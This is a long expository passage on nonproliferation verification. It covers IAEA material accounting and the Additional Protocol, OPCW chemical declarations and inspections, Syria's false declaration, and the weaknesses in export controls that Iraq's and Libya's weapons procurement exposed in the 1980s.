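|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 310.0 | 0.9 |
| Receipts | 640.0 | 1.3 |
| Shipments of finished fuel | 598.0 | 1.2 |
| Waste shipped out | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Closing stock | 346.1 | 1.0 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **2.4** | **2.3** |

The factory should hold 310.0 + 640.0 − 598.0 − 3.5 = 348.5 kg. The operator finds 346.1 kg, so 2.4 kg is unaccounted for. The error on that difference combines the errors on all five entries. If those errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.3 kg.

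A remainder of 2.4 kg is therefore weak evidence that anyone took plutonium. At an honest factory, measurement error alone would produce a remainder at least that large in about one balance in seven. In about half of all balances the remainder would be negative, meaning the operator found more plutonium than the records predicted. Material also sticks to equipment. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up in the glove boxes of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, in places where the instruments could not measure it precisely. The IAEA did not accuse Japan of diversion, and the operator spent years recovering most of the plutonium from the equipment.

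A remainder of zero doesn't prove honesty either, since a dishonest operator could alter an entry to make the accounts balance. Inspectors therefore take their own measurements and compare them with the operator's.

A statistician sets a threshold above which a remainder deserves investigation, chosen so that a plant with no theft would rarely exceed it. If the accepted rate of false alarms is one balance in twenty, the threshold for the Neptune factory is 1.645 times the standard error, or 3.7 kg. A single theft of 8 kg would push the remainder over the threshold 97 per cent of the time. But measurement errors usually grow with the amount of material, while the amount needed for a weapon stays the same. The next table repeats this calculation for larger factories with the same percentage errors.

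| Plutonium received per balance period | Standard error of the balance | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 kg | 2.3 kg | 3.7 kg | 97% |
| 1,920 kg | 6.8 kg | 11.2 kg | 32% |
| 6,400 kg | 22.6 kg | 37.2 kg | 10% |

At the largest factory, the alarm would sound one time in ten after a theft and one time in twenty when nothing had happened, so the balance alone is almost useless. Drawing up the balance more often helps detect a sudden loss, because less material passes through in each period, but it helps less with a slow one. At large plants the agency therefore depends heavily on seals, cameras and instruments that monitor the flow continuously. This limit applies to loose material. At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors count fuel assemblies, so the remainder should be exactly zero and a single missing assembly is easy to notice.

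### North Korea's declaration of 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gives a new member 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea's took effect only in April 1992. In May it sent its initial report, which listed a building at Yongbyon that it called a radiochemical laboratory but that was a plant for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium there once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods.

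Inspectors at Yongbyon took samples of the plutonium and the waste and wiped dust from surfaces in the plant. They could date the samples because separated plutonium usually includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. After one year there are about 5 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after two years about 10. The ratios pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The make-up of the waste also did not match the plutonium that supposedly came from it.

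The IAEA asked for an explanation and did not get a convincing one. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits, of two undeclared sites. American satellite photographs suggested that the sites held waste from the plant, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had actually made. North Korea replied that the sites were military and refused. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council.

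Safeguards worked quickly at North Korea's declared site, where a few samples disproved the government's account of its plant within months of the first inspection. But inspectors could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, because the evidence lay at sites they could not enter. They also needed American intelligence to know which sites to ask to see. The finding did not reverse the programme. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plants, but it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

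### What the accounts leave out

The 1972 model covers nuclear material. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, contain none until they are fed uranium. A state could therefore buy or make thousands of them, along with the machine tools for shaping their parts, without having to record them in its nuclear accounts. Iran and Libya both bought centrifuge equipment from the A.Q. Khan network while under safeguards.

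Early safeguards arrangements usually required a state to send design information for a new plant only 180 days before it brought in nuclear material, so it could lawfully build the whole plant before telling anyone. After the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, the IAEA's board asked states in 1992 to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. That gives inspectors years of notice if the state complies.

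A secret plant supplied with undeclared uranium would not show up in the nuclear material accounts, and routine inspections would do little to reveal it because they concentrate on agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA's board can call for a special inspection elsewhere, but the state can refuse, as North Korea did.

The model also explicitly allows a state to withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. The state must tell the agency how much material is involved and promise not to make weapons with it, but the agency has no right to classified knowledge of the activity. Safeguards resume when the material returns to civil use. Brazil and Australia both plan nuclear-powered submarines, and the European Union noted in June 2026 that the agency was still discussing the arrangements with the states concerned.

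### The Additional Protocol

In February 1993 the IAEA's board endorsed the first scheme for states to report exports of listed nuclear equipment. States could also report trade in nuclear material that their safeguards agreements did not already cover. The agency could then see some purchases that might point to an undeclared plant. But reporting was voluntary, so the agency could not infer anything from the absence of a report.

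The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997, makes equipment reports compulsory for states that bring it into force. A state must describe its uranium mines, the buildings on each nuclear site, its plans for the next ten years and its nuclear research, even where no nuclear material is present. It must also list the workshops that make certain sensitive items, such as centrifuge rotors. Every three months, it must report its exports of listed equipment, with the quantity, the date and the place where the buyer intends to use the goods. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the aim as assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

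Suppose one state reports that it shipped 200 centrifuge casings to a named factory abroad in March. If the importing state also has a Protocol, the agency may ask it to confirm the shipment. If the importer recorded only 150, or none, the mismatch between the two states' declarations is a transfer discrepancy. The cause may be innocent, such as a delivery still at sea when the quarter ended or a different description of the goods. The agency can ask for an explanation and seek access to the factory. Export reports can therefore reveal a suspicious purchase before any uranium arrives, which material accounting cannot do.

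The Protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access." They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting, and may wipe surfaces for traces, as they did at Yongbyon. The state may shield commercial or security secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question. At some places away from nuclear sites, including an importer's factory, a state that cannot provide access need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way.

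The export reports cover equipment made specially for nuclear use but leave out dual-use items, which is a large gap. A precision machine tool, for example, appears in no report to the IAEA, although it may be what lets a state make its own centrifuges. Smuggled shipments also go unreported, because the exporting government does not know that a listed item has left the country. The Protocol also does not require governments to tell the agency which export licences they refused, so the agency does not routinely receive the suspicions that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group share with one another.

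To look for undeclared plants, the agency combines the reports with satellite images, trade data and other information. It also plans inspections around the routes by which a state could get enough material for a weapon, including through secret plants. According to its 2025 report on strengthening safeguards, analysts class a route as near term if the state could complete it in two years or less, and they give shorter routes more attention. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped define a model secret plant so that analysts would estimate these times consistently. By June 2025 the agency had used the refined method to prepare plans for 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. In almost all of them, the expected number of yearly inspections stayed the same or fell. The agency was still adapting the method for states without a Protocol,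 where it has the least information about hidden work.

By 30 June 2025 the Protocol was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the European Union, which makes 146 if no other state has joined or left. The number has grown steadily, but joining is voluntary, and the states without a Protocol in force include some with significant nuclear industries or a history in illicit trade. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) does not list Argentina, Brazil, Egypt or Saudi Arabia as signatories. Malaysia, where the Khan network had centrifuge parts made, signed in 2005 but had not brought its Protocol into force by the end of 2024.

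Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 and applied it provisionally from January 2016 as part of its nuclear deal with the major powers. It stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions. It also cut back inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. For 2025, the agency could draw no conclusion about material Iran had previously declared at several plants, including highly enriched uranium. In November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors visit another enrichment plant or see the plant's design plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

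## How chemical declarations work and what they miss

Nuclear safeguards cover three elements, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have to account for part of an industry that has thousands of plants and makes some ordinary products that can also be used in weapons. Companies tell their governments what they make, use and trade. The governments send yearly reports to the OPCW, whose inspectors visit a sample of the plants.

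The system has worked well for weapons that governments were willing to declare. Eight states declared about 72,300 tonnes, and the United States was the last to finish destroying its stock, in July 2023, according to the OPCW (2025). The OPCW still withholds the name of one of the eight at that state's request.

### The schedules and thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Its three schedules of chemicals determine only what members must report and which plants inspectors may visit. Chlorine, which Syrian forces dropped on towns, is not on any of them.

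Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents such as sarin and mustard, which have very few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack. Schedule 2 consists mostly of precursors with modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that factories often make in very large quantities, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics. A fourth category covers plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because some of these plants have equipment that could also make weapon agents.

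| Category | A plant must be declared if it makes, per year | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | more than 100 grams, for most research laboratories | every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | more than 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | more than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

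For Schedule 2, processing and consumption count as well as production.

Governments report each year's activities within 90 days of the year's end. They also send forecasts before each year begins, at least 90 days ahead for Schedule 1 and 60 days ahead for Schedules 2 and 3. An inspector can therefore compare a plant's planned production with its declared production.

Collecting the figures takes steady work even in a country with a modest industry. British officials deal with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The number of organisations that reported making Schedule 3 chemicals above the threshold fell from 11 in 1997 to none in 2025. But 253 still reported trade or smaller-scale activity, so most of what Britain now declares about scheduled chemicals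 comes from firms that inspectors would not routinely visit.

Many declarations arrive late. The OPCW's April 2026 count of 72 declarations for 2025 includes only those that met the deadline. For 2024, 76 states filed on time and another 25 filed over the following year. Kuwait's declaration came in on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. Some governments lack the legal power to make companies report. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) found that 131 of the 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures it looks for. Another 36 had laws covering only some, and the remaining 26 had passed none or had not reported any to the organisation.

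### Routine inspections

The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice before a routine visit to a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours' notice for a Schedule 3 or unscheduled plant. Inspectors check whether the equipment and records match the declaration and look for signs that the plant makes Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples, but did so in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

That year 5,072 facilities were open to inspection. The last column below shows how long the OPCW would take to visit every facility once at the 2024 pace.

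| Type of facility | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share | Years to visit all once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 |

Inspectors go most often to the plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals. This is sensible, but some unscheduled plants can switch quickly between products, which would make them easier to turn to weapons than a plant that produces one bulk chemical. Operators of a typical unscheduled plant can expect a visit about once in 32 years.

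The 2024 inspections left no unresolved doubts about compliance. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led inspectors to recommend that the state add information to its declaration. Three more visits went to plants that were not open to inspection, because their governments had declared them wrongly. A record like this is fair evidence that declared plants do what their governments report but, as in the nuclear system, weak evidence that no hidden plants exist.

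Coverage has also shrunk. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 during the pandemic and recovered to 200 in 2024 and 2025. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its head warned in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that rising travel costs and security restrictions might prevent it from meeting even the 2026 plan.

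### Challenge inspections

The convention has a much stronger tool for suspected undeclared sites. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and it cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, taken within 12 hours, can stop the inspection. The host may shroud secret equipment or restrict which rooms the team enters, and it can take up to four and a half days to let the team into the site.

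No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and a guilty state might use the days before inspectors entered to clean up, then claim that they had cleared it. It might also demand an inspection of the accuser in return. Members have preferred to ask each other for explanations in private.

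The OPCW's staff cannot act on a suspected violation until a government makes an accusation. In March 2026 the OPCW's head called allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but told the council that the staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". The IAEA, by contrast, could itself demand access to North Korea's suspect sites.

### Trade with states outside the convention

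Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention. Israel signed it in 1993 but has not ratified it. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with these four states, and since April 2000 the same ban has applied to Schedule 2 chemicals. Members may sell these states Schedule 3 chemicals if the buyer's government first certifies who will use the chemicals and for what, and promises that nobody will make weapons with them or pass them on.

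The ban on supplying Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members works much like a supplier group with 193 members. The Australia Group's precursor list is longer, but far fewer governments apply it. The ban also gives outsiders a reason to join, since a state that stays out loses lawful access to these chemicals from nearly every country that makes them. It is hard to judge how much this has mattered, because most states that joined had other reasons.

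Members still export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members. In 2023, seven reported exporting four of these chemicals to three of the four non-members. The safeguard on these sales is weak. The certificate comes from a government that admits no OPCW inspectors, and only the seller reports the sale, so the OPCW has no buyer's figure to compare with the seller's.

### Two reports of the same trade

When both states are members, both must report transfers between them. Suppose one state declares that it exported 300 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical used in cosmetics and cement, to a second state during the year, and the second declares that it received 220 tonnes. The OPCW's staff compare the two totals, find a transfer discrepancy of 80 tonnes and ask both governments to explain it. Importers of nuclear equipment, by contrast, report a shipment only if the IAEA asks.

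For 2023, members declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. Discrepancies appeared in 567 of those 807, or about 70 percent, and involved 89 states.

Schedule 1 trade looks completely different. Both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days before a shipment leaves, and for 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023 both had done so. The numbers are tiny, and officials on both sides know about each shipment in advance. For the other two schedules, governments reconstruct a year of trade afterwards from company returns and customs records, which gives honest mistakes many ways in:

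- **Thresholds.** A state need not report a chemical if its yearly total is small, but some states report everything. Britain applies no minimum at all. Governments also differ over how diluted a chemical in a mixture must be before they stop counting it.
- **Customs codes.** One code may cover a scheduled chemical and several harmless ones, and the clerk at the port of entry may choose a different code from the one the exporter used.
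- **Timing.** A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January falls into different years for the two states.
- **Free ports.** Goods in a free port have not entered the country for customs purposes, so the importing state may leave them out. They may also travel on to a third country while the exporter's records still name the first.

Some importers file nothing. Declarations for 2023 showed 124 members taking part in Schedule 3 trade, but only 102 had filed a declaration for that year by the end of 2024. At least 22 members therefore appear only in their trading partners' reports. Some may have traded too little to have to report.

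With so many innocent mismatches, the comparison gives poor warning of diversion. Nearly all this trade is presumably honest, so about 70 per cent of honest transfers produce a discrepancy. Even if every diverted transfer produced one too, a discrepancy would raise the odds of diversion by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. An official who put the chance of diversion at one in 200 should raise that to about one in 140 after seeing a discrepancy. If governments cut their errors until only one honest transfer in 20 failed to match, a discrepancy would raise the odds twentyfold, bringing the chance to about one in 11. The comparison would then give useful warning without new powers for inspectors.

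Governments are trying to improve their records. The OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that officials from 16 countries met in Madrid in October 2024 to share ways of resolving discrepancies. It also describes training for customs officers in the Pacific and in Portuguese-speaking countries.

Better records would still miss some cheating. Smuggled goods go unreported, as they do in the nuclear system, and if a front company imports a chemical openly and then hands it to the army, the export and import reports still match. Comparing the reports is best suited to catching goods that leave one state lawfully and never reach the state named on the papers.

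### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after sarin rockets killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and while the United States was threatening air strikes. It declared 26 locations connected with its chemical weapons. The declared chemicals it had to send abroad left the country during 2014, and the OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

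Its inspectors soon doubted that the list was complete. From 2014 a special team questioned Syrian officials, took samples and compared the answers with the 2013 declaration. In response, Syria had amended the declaration 20 times by the end of 2024, adding a production facility, four research sites, a substantial quantity of munitions and work on six warfare agents. By then the team had raised 26 issues and settled seven. A Schedule 2 chemical that inspectors had detected in 2018 at a research centre in Barzah, in Damascus, was still unexplained.

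Chemical attacks continued after 2014, and OPCW investigators have attributed attacks to Syria's armed forces in four reports. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. Inspectors had detected years earlier that Syria's declaration was false, and the OPCW said publicly that it could not accept the declaration as accurate and complete. But the inspectors did not know where the missing weapons were, and no member requested a challenge inspection to look for them.

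OPCW inspectors gained access in Syria after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW received information about more than 100 further locations that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By late December 2025 its teams had visited 15 suspected sites and four declared ones, according to the monthly report that Guterres (2025) sent to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 26 December 2025 from the Secretary-General*. Samples from buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent.

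Some evidence disappeared despite Syria's cooperation. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed a visit until 27 January 2026, and when the inspectors arrived the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The new government opened an investigation.

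The largest find came that May. Inspectors discovered dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those Syrian aircraft dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and that the rockets matched the type fired at Ghouta. Syria had left rockets of this type out of its 2013 declaration, which the Ghouta attack had prompted.

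Russia did not accept the finding's implications. Its delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself", while France's delegate said the discovery was only beginning to reveal what Syria had hidden, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia had been Assad's main military backer, and the new Syrian government, which controls the sites, agrees with the inspectors.

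Destruction began in the summer. The OPCW's head told its annual conference of members in November that in August the organization had verified Syria's destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort since 2014. In October, Jeles (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency, in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, that the government had handed over about 100,000 documents. The work is far from finished. In May 2026 the same 19 issues were still open, and inspectors had visited only about a fifth of the suspected sites.

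### Belgian solvents and public trade figures

Between 2014 and 2016, while Syria was amending its declaration, three Belgian companies exported several hundred tonnes of solvents to Syria and Lebanon. The shipments included isopropanol, a common disinfectant that Syria had listed among its weapons materials in 2013. The convention's schedules do not include isopropanol, so countries did not have to report the trade to the OPCW. European Union sanctions did require a licence to sell concentrated isopropanol to Syria, and the companies had not obtained one.

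The case became public through customs statistics. Syrian Archive, a group that collects evidence of abuses in the war, searched the United Nations' open trade database and found that Belgium was still recording isopropanol exports to Syria after the EU had restricted them. It published the finding with the Belgian magazine *Knack* in April 2018. Belgian customs confirmed that it was already prosecuting the companies, and in February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted all three, along with two managers, who received suspended prison sentences. The companies said they had not known they needed a licence. Nobody has shown that the solvents reached the weapons programme.

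The search worked because the question was narrow. EU countries should have been selling almost no concentrated isopropanol to Syria without a licence, so any sizeable figure was worth checking with the licensing office. The OPCW's comparison has no such baseline, because it covers hundreds of lawful trades in which mismatches are normal. Outside researchers also cannot repeat the OPCW's checks, because members' declarations to it are largely confidential, whereas anyone can search the UN's figures.

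A more careful seller could have avoided detection in public trade figures by giving the goods a false code or naming a buyer in another country. The figures also came late, as the solvents had been arriving in Syria since 2014, four years before *Knack* ran its story.

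## Iraq and Libya in the 1980s: buying before the rules were complete

In 1983 the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum, an American oil company, sent Iraq 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in dyes, which Iraq used to make mustard gas. Unlike the Belgian companies that sold solvents to Syria, the subsidiary broke no licensing rule, because Belgium did not control chemical exports at all and the European Community had not listed thiodiglycol. The buyer had no need to hide the destination. Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, recounts that the Dutch firm ordering the chemical showed Phillips documents that named Baghdad.

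Accounts differ on whether the size of the order should have worried Phillips. A company vice-president told a Belgian parliamentary inquiry that makers of farm chemicals often ordered between 500 and 3,000 tonnes of sulphur compounds. A pesticide researcher at the US Department of Agriculture doubted that farming used thiodiglycol at all, and thought other buyers ordered a few tens of tonnes at a time. The inquiry accepted the company's account. Phillips stopped deliveries in 1984 when it learned that Iraq was using mustard gas, before any control required it to stop.

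### Iraq's chemical suppliers

Iraq bought most of its chemical weapons programme openly. UN inspectors later counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to its chemical, biological and missile programmes from the mid-1970s to 1990. About 95 per cent of the precursors for its chemical agents came from abroad, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). In the early years Iraqi agencies signed contracts with manufacturers, who usually arranged the shipping.

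Iraq also bought its factories abroad. The programme operated as a state pesticide enterprise to give foreign contractors a believable story (UN Security Council, 2006). In 1976 Iraq signed a preliminary agreement for a pesticide plant with Pfaudler, an American firm, but the deal lapsed because the Iraqis did not want to build a pilot plant first. Karl Kolb, a West German supplier of laboratory equipment, did deliver a complete pesticide plant over at least two years. The sale had every licence the law required, but its stated purpose was false. The CIA concluded in March 1984 that the company had probably helped Iraq unknowingly.

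Iran had been accusing Iraq of gas attacks for months when the UN Secretary-General sent four specialists to the war zone in March 1984. They took liquid from an unexploded bomb and examined 41 surviving patients. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified the liquid as mustard gas, and found the nerve agent tabun in a second sample that Iranian soldiers had collected, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984). The finding established that someone had used chemical weapons in Iran, and a UN mission in 1986 named Iraqi forces as responsible.

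The specialists had not been asked where the chemicals came from, and SIPRI (1984) still listed the source as uncertain in May 1984. Governments acted before the source was established. On 30 March the United States barred exports of five chemicals to Iran and Iraq, having just intercepted a shipment to Iraq of potassium fluoride, a nerve-agent precursor that needed no licence. In April Britain admitted that its firms had shipped large quantities of precursors to both countries in 1983. The Australia Group began in 1985 as an attempt to make the resulting national lists match.

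Iraq later acknowledged that the controls had hampered its weapons programmes. In the late 1980s its chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment, and it failed to buy fermenters for a biological weapons plant. An admission by the buyer is unusually good evidence of delay, but Iraq continued its chemical attacks, which reached their greatest scale in 1988, four years after the first controls. UNMOVIC (2004) reports that Iraq declared using about 101,000 chemical munitions, holding some 3,000 tonnes of agent, between 1981 and 1988.

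Iraq kept buying precursors by using brokers and shifting its orders to countries that had no controls yet. It obtained more than 1,000 tonnes this way, at a higher price, including several hundred tonnes of one key chemical on a false end-use certificate. After 1984, the weak point in the controls shifted from the lack of a list of controlled chemicals to the reliance on buyers' statements, which licensing offices had few means of checking.

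Officials could also fail to recognise a listed chemical. Belgium had required a licence for thiodiglycol since June 1984. When a Belgian member of the European Parliament asked about it in 1986, the economics minister replied that "T.D.G." stood for tertiary diglycol, which needed no licence.

Prosecutions were few and slow. Dutch officials raided Melchemie, a small trading firm in Arnhem, in 1985 and found proof that it had shipped listed chemicals to Iraq. A court fined it 100,000 guilders the next year. Zanders found no other successful prosecution of a firm in any Australia Group country up to March 1990. In November 1987, prosecutors in Darmstadt, West Germany, began investigating unlicensed exports to Iraq, and they had 29 people and firms searched, according to Bundestag papers. The heaviest sentence came two decades later, against Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader who had sold Iraq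 more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the second half of the 1980s. A court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, and after appeals his sentence was 16 and a half years.

### Iraq's hidden nuclear programme

Unlike chemical weapons, nuclear material was subject to international inspection in the 1980s. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment with undeclared material in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors did not routinely enter. Iraq was also building two large enrichment plants, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, without telling the agency.

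Iraq's main enrichment method used large magnets to separate the two kinds of uranium. The United States had used it during the Second World War, then stopped using it for bulk production and published much of the research. Iraq copied the method from open literature and ordered many of the parts from foreign firms that did not know their purpose. Few exporters were watching for the technology because the nuclear powers considered it obsolete.

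Centrifuges required more outside help. German engineers who had worked on Europe's enrichment programme sold Iraq classified drawings and some parts in the late 1980s. One of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, received a five-year sentence for treason in 1999. These sales were illegal from the start, but much of the special steel and many of the machine tools Iraq bought to make centrifuge parts were not on the trigger list.

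Some sales went through because governments chose to allow them. Iraq tried to get around technology controls by buying companies that owned the technology, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, which withholds their names. The best-known example is Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry that an Iraqi-controlled company acquired in 1987. British ministers licensed its exports to Iraq although intelligence reports had warned that the machines were going to munitions factories. Customs prosecuted three of its executives for misleading the government about the machines' use. The trial collapsed in November 1992 after a former minister, Alan Clark, undermined the claim that the government had been deceived by conceding in court that he had known the machines were unlikely to be for civil use only.

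Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. The ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere in the country, and American intelligence and an Iraqi defector helped them. In June 1991 a team caught up with a truck convoy carrying parts of the enrichment machines, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods in July, and the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any state.

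Iraq kept another plan secret for longer. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it planned to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection and make one bomb quickly, before the agency could react. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and saw nothing wrong. Regular inspection did not deter the plan, and the work continued until Allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. Associates of A.Q. Khan also offered Iraq help in late 1990, but nothing came of it.

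### The plant at Rabta

By the time Libya set out to build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, West Germany had already learned from the Iraqi case that it needed to control factories as well as chemicals. Until 1984 it had required a licence only for equipment specially built to make chemical agents. From 9 August that year the rule covered anything "suitable" for making them. In November the government told its licensing office to refer every application to export such equipment to Libya. Bundesregierung (1989), the federal government's report to parliament after the Rabta scandal broke, gives these dates.

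The company at the centre of the affair, Imhausen-Chemie, did not apply for a licence. It accepted a $150 million contract in 1984, supposedly for medicines and insecticides, and its head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, later admitted that he soon realised the real purpose, according to TIME's *West Germany The Wages of Death*. Imhausen ordered parts for a pharmaceutical factory in Hong Kong and built one there as a cover, but the plans and many of the parts went to Libya. The state-owned engineering firm Salzgitter admitted supplying pipes and electrical equipment for a pharmaceutical plant but at first denied drawing up the plans for Rabta. It later emerged that the two companies had met several times to discuss the construction in Libya.

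The West German authorities had a good lead three and a half years before the affair became public. On 5 July 1985 the embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that named Imhausen and the Hong Kong contract, and gave Libya as the likely destination. The licensing office searched its files and found no licence applications from the company. The foreign intelligence service replied that it had no information to support the tip, and that many German firms could build such a plant.

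The government maintained that until July 1988 it had no evidence solid enough to investigate. Its caution had some basis, because the same intelligence service had believed for five years that Libya was making mustard gas at a different site, Abu Kammash, and withdrew that judgement in October 1988. But the lack of licence applications did not clear Imhausen, since a firm hiding the plant would not have applied. The licensing office was also badly overstretched, with about 80 staff handling some 80,000 applications a year.

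Customs investigators began work in August 1988, after receiving information from the United States. Frustrated by the slow response, Washington made the accusation public around the turn of the year, just before an international conference on chemical weapons opened in Paris on 7 January 1989. Chancellor Helmut Kohl at first rejected the accusation but then had to accept it.

By 13 January the investigators could show only that Imhausen or its affiliates had sent a control unit, plans and know-how to Hong Kong, and probably engineers to Libya. None of this needed a licence, and German law did not forbid a citizen to help build a chemical weapons plant abroad. But in 1990 a judge in Mannheim sentenced Hippenstiel-Imhausen to five years for export violations and tax evasion, the only charges the law allowed. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case* reports that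 three of his staff received sentences of 10 to 16 months in October 1991, one of them suspended, and that 12 more cases were pending. Since the court convicted Hippenstiel-Imhausen under the existing export law, the failure was due partly to gaps in that law and partly to a failure to enforce it.

Belgium was another weak point because it did not require a licence for chemicals in transit. Part of the cargo passed through Antwerp under papers that named Hong Kong. The police arrested two Belgian shippers for fraud and forgery, but prosecutors could not charge them over the shipments themselves.

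### The reforms

Each reform answered a particular failure, though some arrived long after it.

| What failed | Case | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| No list covered the chemical | Thiodiglycol for Iraq, 1983 | National lists in 1984, which the Australia Group began to align in 1985 |
| No common list covered production equipment | Chemical plant for Iraq and Libya | Australia Group controls on chemical plant equipment, by the early 1990s |
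| The buyer lied about the use or destination | Precursors for Iraq; parts for Rabta | Exchange of intelligence on suspect buyers; Belgian transit licences from December 1989 |
| The law ignored know-how and work abroad | Engineers at Rabta | A 1990 German law against helping to make chemical weapons anywhere |
| Nuclear dual-use goods were off the trigger list | Machine tools and steel for Iraq | The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, 1992 |
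| The state hid its plants from inspectors | Iraq's enrichment sites | Earlier reporting of new plants from 1992; the Additional Protocol, 1997 |

Commercial interests slowed several of these changes. The European Community adopted a common rule on chemical exports in February 1989, almost five years after France, Greece and Denmark had rejected one. In West Germany the governing Christian Democrats delayed the tougher parts of their own government's package and pressed for shorter prison terms. Belgium's new orders identified the chemicals by customs code, which made a mistake like the minister's less likely. But Zanders judged that the orders still contained nothing to deter a company intent on breaking the law.

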